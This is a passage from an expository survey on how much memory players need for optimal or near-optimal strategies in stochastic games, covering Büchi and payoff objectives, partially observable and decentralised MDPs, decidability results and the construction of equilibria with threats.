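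If the sum is finite, the opponent always picks 1 and play moves outwards, so the player can win only by predicting 1. But at every state of an inner game far enough out, the player has at least one memory state from which they will hardly ever predict 1 afterwards. If the player enters that memory state, they give up almost all chance of winning at this position. If they avoid it, they have only k memory states left for the inner game G_k, and the opponent can make them lose that game with probability close to 1. The opponent keeps the remaining chances of winning so small that their sum over all positions is close to 0.

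In the final game, the opponent first chooses k. If the player has a clock and a thousand memory states, for example, the opponent chooses G_1000. A strategy with a clock and finite private memory can therefore guarantee no winning probability above 0, although a player with unlimited memory can win with probability 1 from every state.

This requires an opponent who can choose infinitely often among infinitely many actions. If every play contains only finitely many such choices, one bit of public memory is enough for ε-optimal play, though even one such choice can make that bit necessary.

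With a co-Büchi objective, the opponent doesn't need infinitely many actions at any state. We can replace the choice of a whole number with an infinite chain of states, where the opponent chooses n by leaving at the nth state. In a reachability game, an opponent who never left the chain would avoid the target forever and win, but a co-Büchi objective can count staying forever as a win for the player. In Büchi games with infinitely many states but finitely many moves per state, the Büchi player, who wants to keep reaching targets, therefore needs at most a clock and one bit, while the co-Büchi player, who wants to prevent this, may need more than a clock and any finite memory. In finite concurrent games, the co-Büchi player has ε-optimal memoryless strategies.

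### Counting rewards as well as steps

A reward counter holds the sum of all rewards so far, so unlike a clock it can have different values after two histories of the same length. Mayr and Munday (2023), in *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives*, worked out when a single player in a game with countably many states needs a clock, a reward counter or both. The player aims to maximise the probability that a sequence has a limit inferior of at least 0. The sequence can consist of the individual rewards (point payoff), the averages so far (mean payoff) or the totals so far (total payoff).

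For point payoff, the player needs no memory if only finitely many states can follow each state. Otherwise they may need a clock. Suppose the player repeatedly chooses a number i and then receives a reward of −1 with probability 2^(−i). With finite memory, the player receives −1 infinitely often with probability 1. A player with a clock can choose 1, 2, 3 and so on. They then receive −1 only once on average, so with probability 1 they receive it finitely many times and win.

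A clock and a reward counter together are always enough for mean payoff. The average so far is the total reward divided by the number of steps, so a player with both counters can always compute it. Mayr and Munday encode both counters in the state and treat the current average as an immediate reward. This gives a point-payoff problem whose state already includes the clock, so the player needs no further memory.

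A copying game shows that a clock and finite memory are not enough. In round n, chance picks a branch i and pays the player i · m_n, where m_n is far larger than anything the player could have earned before. The player then picks a branch j and pays back j · m_n. If j is greater than i, the average falls to −1 or lower. If j is less than i, the average is safe, but lower branches carry a higher risk of losing for good. The player should therefore choose j = i. The number of branches grows without limit, so from some round on, a player with finite memory confuses at least two of them in every round. A player with a reward counter can see from the total which branch chance picked.

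The probabilities make both kinds of mistake fatal in the long run. Chance picks branch 0 with probability 1/log n and branch 1 with probability 1/log log n. If the player picks branch 0, the risk of losing for good is 1/(n log n). Picking branch 0 only when chance has done so contributes a risk of

1/log n · 1/(n log n) = 1/(n (log n)²)

in round n, and these risks have a finite sum. If the player also picks branch 0 after chance has picked branch 1, the additional risk is

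1/log log n · 1/(n log n) = 1/(n log n log log n),

which has an infinite sum. Picking branch 1 after chance has picked branch 0 is no better, because the average then falls to −1 or lower infinitely often.

In a second version of the game, the branches that chance can pick differ in length instead of reward. The player then takes a temporary loss, and a longer branch allows a larger loss without lowering the average much. The player again has to copy chance's choice, but can now learn what it was only from the clock. So a reward counter and finite memory are not enough either.

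For total payoff, a reward counter is enough if each state has only finitely many possible successors. Otherwise, the player may need a step counter as well. In all of these cases the strategies can be pure, and optimal strategies, where they exist, need no more memory than ε-optimal ones.

The table lists the memory sufficient for ε-optimal play. "Finite choice" means that both players have finitely many actions at each state or, for the three payoff objectives, that only finitely many states can follow each state.

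| Objective | Game class | Sufficient memory |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi | Finite, turn-based | None |
| Büchi | Finite, concurrent | Clock and one public bit |
| Büchi | Countable, one player or finite choice | Clock and one public bit |
| Co-Büchi | Finite, concurrent | None |
| Co-Büchi | Countable, two players, finite choice | Can exceed a clock and any finite private memory |
| Transience | Countable, finite choice | None |
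| Reachability | Countable, one player | None |
| Reachability | Countable, finite choice, known starting state | None |
| Reachability | Countable, finite choice, one strategy for all starting states | One public bit |
| Reachability | Countable, opponent has infinitely many actions | Can exceed a clock and any finite private memory |
| Point payoff | Countable, one player, finite choice | None |
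| Point payoff | Countable, one player, infinite choice | Clock |
| Mean payoff | Countable, one player | Clock and reward counter |
| Total payoff | Countable, one player, finite choice | Reward counter |
| Total payoff | Countable, one player, infinite choice | Clock and reward counter |

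## Why do long-run averages and combined goals call for ever longer phases?

A long-run average can require infinite memory even with one player and no chance moves. In the earlier example, the player must visit a state infinitely often, receiving a reward of −1 each time, and still keep the long-run average at 0 or above. The player can do this by doubling the gap between visits. A strategy with finite memory that keeps visiting the state does so at least once every L stages on average, for some number L, so its average reward is at most −1/L.

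Instead of doubling, the gaps between visits can grow by one stage each time. If the player waits one stage before the first visit, two before the second and so on, they make about 1,400 visits in the first million stages, which gives an average of about −0.0014. The average still tends to 0, even though the total loss grows without limit. In the repeated Hide-or-Run game, by contrast, the player had to keep the sum of all risks finite.

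The same need for memory arises in games with an opponent or chance states, because these include one-player games without chance as a special case.

### Averages with a parity condition

The visiting game is a simple mean-payoff-parity game, where the payoff is the lower long-run average (the limit inferior) of the rewards if the play satisfies a parity condition, and minus infinity otherwise. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) describes an optimal strategy for games with one player and no chance. The player goes to a part of the graph where every state can be reached from every other and the smallest colour is even, and picks the cycle there with the highest average reward. In round i, the player makes a detour to a state with the smallest colour and then follows the cycle for i steps. The detours have bounded length, so their share of the play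 tends to zero and the long-run average equals that of the cycle.

In these one-player games, exactly optimal play needs either no memory or an infinite amount. The argument comes from *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (2009). A player with finite memory ends up repeating one closed route, which may consist of several smaller loops. If some loops have a higher average than others, the player can do better by following the best one for longer and longer. If all the loops have the same average, the player can follow a single loop that contains the smallest colour, which takes no memory.

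Against an opponent, the player still has an optimal strategy, and Bouyer and colleagues prove that the opponent has an optimal positional one. *Energy Parity Games* (2010) notes that the player's strategy can be split into several memoryless ones. The player needs unlimited memory only to decide when to switch between them.

If the condition is co-Büchi, both players have optimal positional strategies. The player then only has to stop visiting certain states and has no reason to return to them.

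### Why the exact inequality matters

In the visiting game, the player needs infinite memory only when the threshold is exactly 0. No strategy achieves an average above 0, and for any threshold below 0 the player can visit the penalized state with a small fixed probability, which requires no memory.

Dantam and Mayr use this kind of slack for goals that combine a parity condition with a strictly positive average. Suppose a player gains a reward of 0.1 per stage, and each detour to a required colour reduces the total reward by 10. The average stays positive as long as detours happen less than once every 100 stages, so they don't have to become rarer over time. In an MDP, the player can make the detours at random with a small fixed probability, which requires no memory.

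Against an opponent, a randomising player needs at most as many memory states as there are even colours. When the most important colour is even, the strategy has two phases. In the first, the player plays mostly for the average but heads for that colour with a small probability. This phase has a small chance of ending at every stage. If it ends where the player cannot force a chance of reaching the colour, the player switches to a strategy for the remaining colours until the opponent lets play return. The opponent can cut this second phase short while the player is losing, so the first phase must last long enough, on average, to make up for the loss. The chance of ending at each stage sets this average length, so the player doesn't have to store the time.

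Dantam and Mayr use a copying game to show that fewer memory states may not be enough. In each round, the opponent picks an even number x from 2 to 2n, and the player loses x − 1 points. The player then picks an odd number y below 2n and gains y + 1 points. To win, the player needs a positive average, and the largest number that either of them picks infinitely often must be even. The player can win by choosing y = x − 1 in every round, which gains one net point per round and keeps the player's odd number below the opponent's even one.

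This takes n memory states. Against an opponent who always picks 2, the player needs a memory state in which they only pick 1, or they will pick a larger odd number infinitely often. If the opponent always picks 4, the player loses money in that state, so they need another in which they never pick more than 3. Each further even number requires one more state. With fewer than n states, the player cannot guarantee any positive probability of winning, even if the memory is private.

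Copying is also exactly optimal in this game. It earns one point every four stages, and no strategy does better against an opponent who always picks 2. Optimal play against an opponent can therefore require some memory, but only a finite amount. The copying game is a counterexample to the claim in *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* that this cannot happen, even with an opponent.

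### Two averages at once

A goal that combines two long-run averages can require infinite memory even without a parity condition. *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (Velner, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two states and one player. A loop at the first state earns 2 points of one kind, a loop at the second state earns 2 points of another kind, and crossing between the states earns nothing. The player wants a high long-run average for both kinds.

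The running average may keep rising and falling instead of settling down. Its limit inferior is called the lower average, and its limit superior is called the upper average. A high upper average only requires the running average to be high infinitely often.

| Strategy | Lower averages | Upper averages |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on one loop forever | (2, 0) or (0, 2) | (2, 0) or (0, 2) |
| Take each loop 1,000 times before crossing | (0.999, 0.999) | (0.999, 0.999) |
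| In round n, take each loop n times | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| In phase n, stay on one loop n times as long as the whole play so far, then change loops | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |

In the third strategy, N rounds take N(N + 3) stages and yield N(N + 1) points of each kind. After 100 rounds, both averages are 101/103, or about 0.98. They hardly change within a round, because each new round is short compared with the play so far.

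In the fourth strategy, each new phase is long compared with the play so far. Phase 99 takes up at least 99% of all stages up to its end, so when it ends, one average is at least 1.98 and the other at most 0.02. By the end of the next phase, the averages have swapped places. The phases grow so fast that after ten of them the play is tens of millions of stages long.

No finite machine achieves (1, 1). A finite machine's two averages add up to twice the share of stages it spends on the loops. If it keeps crossing between the loops, it does so at a fixed positive rate, so the sum is below 2. If it stops crossing, one of the averages is 0.

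The long-run averages depend only on how often the play uses each move, so one can look for suitable frequencies by solving linear equations and inequalities. Chatterjee and Doyen (2016), in *Perfect-Information Stochastic Games with Generalized Mean-Payoff Objectives*, use this to explain what infinite memory adds. To get (1, 1), the player must spend half the time on each loop, which leaves a frequency of 0 for crossing. With infinite memory, the player can keep that frequency at 0 and still cross infinitely often, whereas a finite machine with a crossing frequency of 0 eventually stops crossing.

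Subtracting 1 from every reward also shows the difference. The goal becomes an average of at least 0 for both kinds of points. Taking a loop now moves one point from one running total to the other, and crossing takes one point from each. After 100 rounds of the third strategy, which last 10,300 stages, both totals are at −200. This shortfall grows without limit, but the number of stages grows faster, so the average tends to 0.

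A player with finite memory cannot let a running total fall without limit and still keep its average at 0 or above. Velner and colleagues prove that finite memory is enough to keep all the averages at 0 or above exactly when the player can keep all the running totals above some fixed level. If a player with finite memory could repeat a cycle that loses points of some kind, the total and the average for that kind would both eventually be negative.

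A player who accepts a small error does not need infinite memory for the lower averages. If the player crosses with probability 1/1,000 at every stage, both averages are 0.999 with probability 1. For the upper averages, even near-optimal play needs infinite memory. A player with infinite memory can get (2, 2), but a finite machine cannot even get (1.5, 1.5), because its upper averages equal its lower averages, which add up to at most 2.

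The memory needed also depends on whether the player wants both averages in the same play or only in expectation. A player who starts at the first loop can toss a coin once and then either stay there or move to the other loop for good. The expected averages are (1, 1), although every play gives (2, 0) or (0, 2). *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) proves that finite memory with randomisation is always enough for goals about expected averages in finite MDPs. If the lower averages must meet their thresholds in the same play with a given probability, achieving this exactly can require infinite memory, but memoryless randomised strategies come as close as we like.

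Expected averages may still require some memory, even if we allow a small error. Suppose the player cannot return from the second loop to the first. A memoryless player then either stays at the first loop forever or eventually leaves it with probability 1, so the expected averages are (2, 0) or (0, 2). Brázdil and colleagues correct an earlier paper's claim that memoryless randomised strategies can approximate every achievable pair.

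### Several averages against an opponent

Chatterjee and Doyen study turn-based games with chance and an opponent, in which the player wants to meet several average-reward thresholds in the same play with the highest possible probability. They cite electric power distribution in aircraft as an application with all these features. Basset, Kwiatkowska and colleagues had earlier constructed strategies that come within a small error of the thresholds, in *Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games with Multiple Long-Run Objectives*.

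The one-player examples already show that infinite memory can achieve more than finite memory. The difference is sometimes as large as possible, as in the two-loop game with threshold (1, 1), where the player wins with certainty using infinite memory and with probability 0 using any finite amount of memory.

If the player is limited to finite memory, the amount they need depends on whether there is an opponent. In an MDP, a memoryless randomised strategy can reproduce the frequencies of any finite machine once the play has settled into a set of states it never leaves, so the best finite-memory strategy needs no memory. With an opponent, the player may need exponentially many memory states even if they randomise. Chatterjee and Doyen prove this with nearly the same game of k two-way choices that Dantam and Mayr use, in which the player needs 2^k memory states. Chatterjee and Doyen also prove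 an upper bound of d^k memory states, where k is the number of states the opponent controls and d is the number of possible actions.

It can be easier to decide what a player can achieve with infinite memory than with finite memory. The table gives the complexity of deciding whether the player can meet all the thresholds with at least a given probability.

| Player's memory | Lower averages | Upper averages |
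|---|---|---|
| Finite | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Unlimited | coNP-complete | In both NP and coNP |

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in NP if every "yes" answer does. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP. For finite memory and for lower averages, the proof of a "no" is a positional strategy for the opponent. Fixing this strategy leaves an MDP, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

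Upper averages are easier with unlimited memory because the player can pursue them one at a time. Chatterjee and Doyen show how to meet all the thresholds together if the player can meet each one separately with probability 1 from every state. Suppose that all the thresholds are 0, that no reward is below −5 and that 1,000 stages have passed. The player then follows a strategy for one of the averages for at least 5 million stages. Its total before this phase was at least −5,000, which lowers the new average by at most 0.001. The player then pursues the next average in an even longer phase. This doesn't work for lower averages, because the others may fall during each phase. In the two-loop game, the player can get a lower average of 2 for either reward alone but only (1, 1) for both together.

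All these games have a well-defined value even if the player and the opponent are both limited to finite memory. Chatterjee and Doyen show that this can fail for other objectives. Their example resembles the two-state game by Dantam and Mayr in which the player has to make up for losses in the opponent's state, but it requires an upper average of at least 0 instead of a limit on how far the running total falls. If both are limited to finite memory, whoever has to choose a strategy first loses, because the other can then stay one stage longer on each visit. With unlimited memory, the player wins regardless of who chooses first.

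### When each goal has its own probability

So far, each play has either met all its thresholds or failed. A player may instead have a separate target for each goal, such as reaching one state with probability at least x and another with probability at least y, or earning expected total rewards of at least x and y. The best combinations of targets form the Pareto curve, where the player cannot raise one target without lowering another. The player may only be able to get arbitrarily close to a point on this curve, without achieving it exactly.

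In the one-player games of Brázdil and colleagues, the player can achieve every point on the curve exactly. This may not be possible against an opponent. *Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games* (Brenguier and Forejt, 2016) reports an earlier result that games with several expected total rewards may have no Pareto-optimal strategy. *On Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives* (Chen, Forejt and colleagues) proves that an optimal strategy, when one exists, may need both infinite memory and randomisation.

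Such games may also not be determined, so the result can depend on who must reveal their strategy first. In a small example from Winkler and Weininger (2021), *Stochastic Games with Disjunctions of Multiple Objectives*, a fair coin decides whether the player or the opponent chooses between two end states. The player wants one of the two states to be reached with probability at least 0.6.

If the player reveals their strategy first, the opponent can choose the end states with the opposite probabilities. For example, if the player picks the first end state with probability 0.8, the opponent picks it with probability 0.2. Both end states then have a probability of exactly 0.5, and the player fails. If the opponent reveals their strategy first, the player always picks the end state the opponent favours. That end state has a probability of at least 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75, so the player succeeds.

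Martin's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies when each play has a payoff and the players care about the expected payoff. The goal in this game involves a probability of 0.6, which cannot be expressed as a payoff for a single play. The theorem does apply when a player must meet several average-reward thresholds in the same play, because each play is then either a win or a loss.

For goals of this "at least one of" type, randomisation can reduce the memory needed from infinite to finite. Winkler and Weininger consider n alternatives, each requiring the player to reach or avoid certain states with a given probability. A player who can randomise needs at most 2^n − 1 memory states, or seven for three alternatives, while a player limited to pure strategies may need infinitely many. Pure strategies can also require infinite memory when all the goals must be met. In *Synthesis for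 Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (2013), Chen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore construct strategies with randomly updated memory for games of this kind that are certain to end.

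## What does hidden information add?

In all the games so far, players can see the current state. A player who sees only signals about the state may need infinite memory, even in a game with one player, three states and two actions. The same game would require no memory if the state were visible.

An MDP with hidden states is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each stage the player chooses an action, and chance then determines the next state and a signal. The player sees only the signal, and several states may produce the same one. In a blind MDP there is only one possible signal, so the player learns nothing from it.

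### Beliefs as memory

The player can still use past actions and signals to work out how likely each state is. The resulting probability distribution over states is the player's belief. Suppose the player thinks that the state is s with probability b(s), takes action a and sees signal z. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = Σ b(s) p(s′, z | s, a) / P(z).

Here p(s′, z | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′ and produces the signal z. The sum runs over all states s, and P(z) is the total probability of seeing z.

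The belief contains everything the player can infer from the past about the current state. We can therefore treat beliefs as the states of a new MDP in which nothing is hidden. But a finite POMDP can produce infinitely many beliefs. *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2019) points out that tracking them may take more and more memory as play goes on.

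### Waiting longer before each risk

*Probabilistic Automata over Infinite Words* (Baier, Bertrand and Größer, 2009) describes an automaton that we can turn into a one-player game. A machine is either ready or unready, and the player cannot see which. If it is unready, it becomes ready with probability 1/2 each time the player waits. Once ready, it stays ready until the player starts it. Starting a ready machine succeeds and makes it unready again, but starting an unready one breaks it for good. The player wants to start the machine successfully infinitely many times.

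A player who could see the state would wait until the machine was ready and win with probability 1. Without seeing it, the player knows only that the machine is still unready after k waits with probability 2^(−k). If the player waits k_1 times before the first start, k_2 times before the second and so on, every start succeeds with probability

(1 − 2^(−k_1)) · (1 − 2^(−k_2)) · (1 − 2^(−k_3)) · …

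The table compares a player who waits i + 1 times before start i with one who always waits twice.

| Start | Growing waits | Risk of this start | Chance of no failure so far | Chance with two waits every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 66% | 56% |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 62% | 42% |
| 4 | 5 | 1/32 | 60% | 32% |
| 10 | 11 | 1/2,048 | 58% | 6% |

With growing waits, the risks have a finite sum and the player succeeds forever with probability about 0.58, but with a constant number of waits, the machine eventually breaks with probability 1. A larger constant only delays this. With ten waits every time, the chance of getting through 710 starts is about one half.

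If the player waits i + 10 times before start i, the probability of succeeding forever is above 0.999. The value of the game is therefore 1, but no strategy achieves it because every start carries some risk. A finite-memory strategy wins with probability 0, for the same reason as in the repeated Hide-or-Run game.

The number of waits can also grow more slowly. With about 1.5 · log₂ i waits before start i, the player waits only 30 times before the millionth start. The risks are then roughly 1/i^1.5, and their sum is still finite. But if each wait made the machine ready with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same schedule would give risks of about 1/i^0.77, and the machine would eventually break with probability 1. Whether a strategy has any chance of winning can therefore depend on the exact transition probabilities. Baier and colleagues contrast this with finite MDPs whose states are visible,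 where it depends only on which transitions are possible.

Sometimes even the belief isn't enough to choose the next action. Suppose the player can see when the machine breaks. After every successful start, the player then knows that the machine is unready, so the belief is the same after the first success as after the thousandth. A strategy that depends only on the belief takes the same risk each time and wins with probability 0. (If the player can't see a breakdown, the belief includes the probability that the machine is already broken. This rises with every start, so the player can use it to tell how many starts there have been.)

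A small change to the rules lets the player win with probability 1. Under the new rules, a failed start only leaves the machine unready, and the player must succeed infinitely often and fail only finitely often, which is a parity objective. If the player waits i + 1 times before start i, the expected total number of failures is 1/2, so with probability 1 there are finitely many. A player with finite memory who keeps starting the machine fails infinitely often with probability 1.

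### Why the set of possible states is not enough

A player who remembers only which states are possible, and not their probabilities, needs finite memory but can't tell when to start the machine. It may be ready or unready after one wait, and the same is true after a thousand.

The set of possible states can be too little to remember even when finite memory is enough. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, give an example with four good states, X, X′, Z and Z′, and two bad ones. The player starts in one of the six at random, never learns which, and wants to visit the bad states only finitely often. Each good state has one safe action:

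- Action a leads from X to X′ and from Z′ to Z.
- Action b leads from X′ to X and from Z to Z′.

The wrong action leads to a bad state, from which the play returns at random to one of two good states. All six states remain possible whatever the player does. A player who remembers only the set of possible states must therefore use the same action or the same random mixture every time, and so visits bad states infinitely often with probability 1.

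The player can win by alternating between a and b, which takes two memory states. After each visit to a bad state, the alternation has probability 1/2 of matching the state the play returns to. Once it matches, every later action is safe. The player therefore wins with probability 1 without ever knowing which state the play is in.

### Deciding whether a player can win

No algorithm can decide in every game whether a player with partial information can achieve a parity objective with probability 1. The problem is undecidable even for a blind player without an opponent.

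The proofs use the same effect as the growing waits. Suppose a blind player repeats a task forever and loses at the first failure. The player can have a positive chance of never failing exactly when they can make the chance of success in a single attempt as close to 1 as they like. Whether they can do this is undecidable, so it is also undecidable whether they can have a positive chance of never failing. *Two Recursively Inseparable Problems for Probabilistic Automata* (2017) uses this link, which goes back to Baier and colleagues. Baier and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide whether a blind player can satisfy a co-Büchi objective with probability 1.

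The problem becomes decidable if the player must use finite memory. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol prove that if some finite-memory strategy wins a POMDP with probability 1, then so does one with at most 2^(3dn) memory states, where n is the number of states and d the number of colours. The decision problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time.

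*The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2014) extends this result to games where player 1 has partial information and the opponent sees the exact state. *Games with a Weak Adversary* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2014) covers games where the opponent sees at least as much as player 1 but not necessarily everything. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether player 1 can win with probability 1.

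| What the players see | Player 1's memory | Difficulty for parity objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 sees signals, no opponent | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Player 1 sees signals, no opponent | Finite | EXPTIME-complete |
| Player 1 sees signals, opponent sees the state | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Player 1 sees signals, opponent sees the state | Finite | EXPTIME-complete |
| Player 1 sees signals, opponent sees at least as much | Finite, pure strategies | Complete for doubly exponential time |
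| Both see only signals, opponent has unlimited memory | Finite | Undecidable |
| Both see only signals, opponent has finite memory | Finite | Open in 2014 |

If both players see only signals and the opponent's memory is unlimited, limiting player 1's memory doesn't make the problem decidable. In some games player 1 has no real choices, so the problem becomes whether the opponent can achieve their goal alone, which is again an undecidable one-player problem.

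Reachability games are easier. *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides* (2008) proves that in every reachability game where the players see only their own signals and actions, either player 1 can win with probability 1, the opponent can win with probability 1, or each can guarantee a positive probability of winning. An algorithm can decide which case holds in doubly exponential time.

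Finite memory is enough for player 1 in these reachability games, but the amount can be enormous. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) proves that pure strategies need at most exponential memory if player 1 has partial information and the opponent sees everything. If player 1 sees everything and the opponent doesn't, the memory that pure strategies need can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. A better-informed player can win from more states, but winning from those additional states may require far more complicated strategies. Randomised strategies need no memory when player 1 sees everything.

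### Long-run averages and occasional revelations

Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto prove that a player in a POMDP can use finite memory to come within any fixed error of the best possible long-run average reward. The machine shows why average objectives can need less memory than parity objectives. Suppose the player earns one point per successful start and a breakdown is permanent. If the player waits longer and longer between starts, the average tends to 0. If the player starts the machine at a fixed positive rate, it eventually breaks, so the average again tends to 0. The best average is therefore 0, which the player can get by never starting the machine.

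In the general proof, the player first steers towards a favourable belief and then plays in long blocks of fixed length. The player groups the possible starting states by the long-run average that the strategy would earn from each. Between blocks, the player remembers only, for each group, the set of states the play could now be in if it had started in that group. There are finitely many possibilities for what the player remembers.

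This existence result does not give an algorithm for finding the best average. For any average below the best, a computer can eventually find a finite machine that beats it by trying larger and larger machines. But the search doesn't show whether a still larger machine would do better. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can even approximate the best average in every POMDP.

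These difficulties disappear if the player sometimes learns the exact state. Suppose a light shows the machine's true state with probability 1% at each stage. The player can wait for the light to show that the machine is ready and then start it. This strategy wins with probability 1 and needs no memory beyond the latest signal.

In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) study POMDPs where every state the play visits has a positive probability of being revealed. They prove that an algorithm that tracks only which states are possible can decide whether a player can satisfy a parity objective with probability 1. They also show that such revelations are not enough to make two-player games decidable.

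*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) proves that optimal strategies for parity objectives always exist in these POMDPs, and that an algorithm can approximate the best winning probability in exponential time. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) proves that approximating the best long-run average is EXPTIME-complete.

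### Teams with separate observations

In a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), several players share a reward but not their observations. They can agree on their strategies in advance, but *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) explains that they cannot explicitly share information during play, so each has to act on their own history.

Suppose two players earn a reward only if both press a button while a machine is ready. The machine is equally likely to be ready or unready, and each player has a private light that shows its state correctly with probability 80%. A player whose light shows "ready" is 80% sure that the machine is ready. But the other light also shows "ready" with probability only

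0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68.

If the partner presses only when their own light shows "ready", the player can be only 68% sure that the partner will press. The player therefore needs more than a belief about the machine to choose an action.

After ten such signals, the partner may have seen any of 1,024 sequences, and their action can depend on which one. A player has to consider the probability of each sequence together with the state of the machine. The partner also has to consider what the first player may have seen. Yin (2026), in *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable*, describes how this leads to beliefs about what others know, including what they know about one's own knowledge, and often to infinitely many information states.

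*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) describes how to limit this by giving each player a finite-memory strategy, also called a finite controller. If the partner's controller has m memory states and the game has n states, the other player faces an ordinary POMDP with m · n states, because the partner's history affects its later actions only through the controller's current memory state.

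The team can then improve one controller at a time, but this may not lead to the best pair. For instance, if neither player ever presses the button, neither can gain by pressing it alone. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) offers an algorithm for strategies with limited memory in games of known length. The algorithm always converges, but convergence doesn't guarantee that the result is optimal.

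With discounting, finite controllers can come arbitrarily close to the best result because rewards in the distant future hardly matter. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each stage counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The discounted rewards after the first 66 stages then total less than 0.01, so the players can stop recording observations after stage 66. But if each observation is one of two signals, a controller that stores every possible history of those stages needs about 2^66 memory states.

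Without discounting, finite controllers can fail completely, as they do in the single-player machine game. A POMDP is a team with one member, so a team's best long-run average is also impossible to approximate in general.

Adding a second player to a team can make it undecidable whether the team can achieve even a simple goal. In *Games with a Weak Adversary*, Chatterjee and Doyen recall that no algorithm can always decide whether two allies can reach a target against an opponent who sees everything, even in games without chance. The problem is decidable if one ally sees everything the other sees.

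Yin proves that a much more restricted problem is undecidable too. A finite system produces a sequence of events, and each of two team members sees only some of them. Both then send one bit to a centre, which outputs 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The team wants the output to be 1 exactly when the sequence belongs to a given set that a finite automaton can recognise. No algorithm can always decide whether suitable rules for choosing the bits exist, even though the members may remember everything they see.

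Each member chooses a bit based on what they saw, and each sequence of events determines whether the two members' bits must be equal or different. Another sequence may look the same to the first member but different to the second, which ties a third bit to the first two. The team fails exactly when a chain of such requirements contradicts itself, and no algorithm can always tell whether such a chain exists. The problem is decidable if the centre instead outputs the AND or the OR of the two bits.

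## How is a strategy with infinite memory built and proved correct?

When all players use finite-memory strategies with deterministic updates, a computer can check whether the strategies form an equilibrium. The game and the memories together form a finite Markov chain, so solving a finite system of linear equations gives each player's probability of winning. To check whether a player could do better, the computer fixes only the other players' strategies. This gives a finite MDP, which standard algorithms can solve for omega-regular objectives.

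If the strategies need infinite memory, the chain is infinite too. Ummels and Wojtczak give it a separate state for every history, so it forms an infinite tree. Some facts about finite chains fail in infinite ones. In a finite chain, if play can reach a target from every state, it reaches the target with probability 1. Suppose instead that play starts at stage 1, and at each stage t it hits the target with probability 1/(t + 1)² and otherwise moves on to stage t + 1. Play can reach the target in one step from every stage, but the probability that it ever does is only 1/2.

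A deviating player may also have no best reply. Suppose a player can wait as many times as they like before handing over the move. If they hand it over after n waits, the other player lets them win with probability n/(n + 1), but if they wait forever, they lose. They can make their probability of winning as close to 1 as they like, but one more wait would always increase it.

Proving that a player cannot gain requires an argument that covers all deviations at once. Ummels and Wojtczak show that it is enough to consider pure deviations. Suppose randomised deviations could raise a player's winning probability by up to 0.1. A general theorem about infinite games provides a pure strategy that comes within 0.05 of the best possible result in the tree, so some pure deviation gains at least 0.05.

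### Probabilities of infinite plays

Single infinite plays often have probability 0, so we can't find a player's chance of winning by adding up the winning plays. Instead, we start from histories. Once all strategies are fixed, each history determines the probabilities of the next move, and the probability of a longer history is the product of the probabilities of its moves. In the example with the target, the probability that play misses it at each of the first k stages is

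(1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/9) · … · (1 − 1/(k + 1)²) = (k + 2)/(2(k + 1)).

These numbers are 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 and so on. They fall towards 1/2, which is the probability of missing the target forever.

Each history stands for the set of all plays that begin with it. Carathéodory's extension theorem extends the probabilities of these sets to all Borel sets, which are the sets built from history sets using complements and countable unions and intersections. A Büchi objective is a Borel set because "at least one visit after stage n" is a countable union of history sets, and "infinitely many visits" is the intersection of these unions over all n. All the win-or-lose objectives discussed so far are Borel sets.

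Most proofs then need only one more rule. The probability that a history h occurs and a player then wins is the probability of h times the probability that the player wins if everyone continues their strategy from h. If the objective is prefix-independent, the rest of the game is the original game started from the current state.

### How to attach threats to a plan

A plan for a finite turn-based game gives each player a strategy. Ummels and Wojtczak call a plan favourable if, after every history that can occur under it, each player's chance of winning is at least their value at the current state. Every equilibrium is favourable, because a player who would get less than their value after some history could follow the plan until then and switch to a strategy that guarantees more.

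Conversely, when the objectives are prefix-independent, the players can turn any pure favourable plan into an equilibrium with the same result.

1. For each player, the others agree in advance on a pure strategy that is optimal for them as a coalition against that player.
2. Everyone follows the plan as long as the history agrees with it.
3. After a departure, the players look for the last state at which the history still agreed with the plan. The owner of that state is the deviator. The others switch to their coalition strategy against the deviator, as if the game had started at the state to which the deviator moved.

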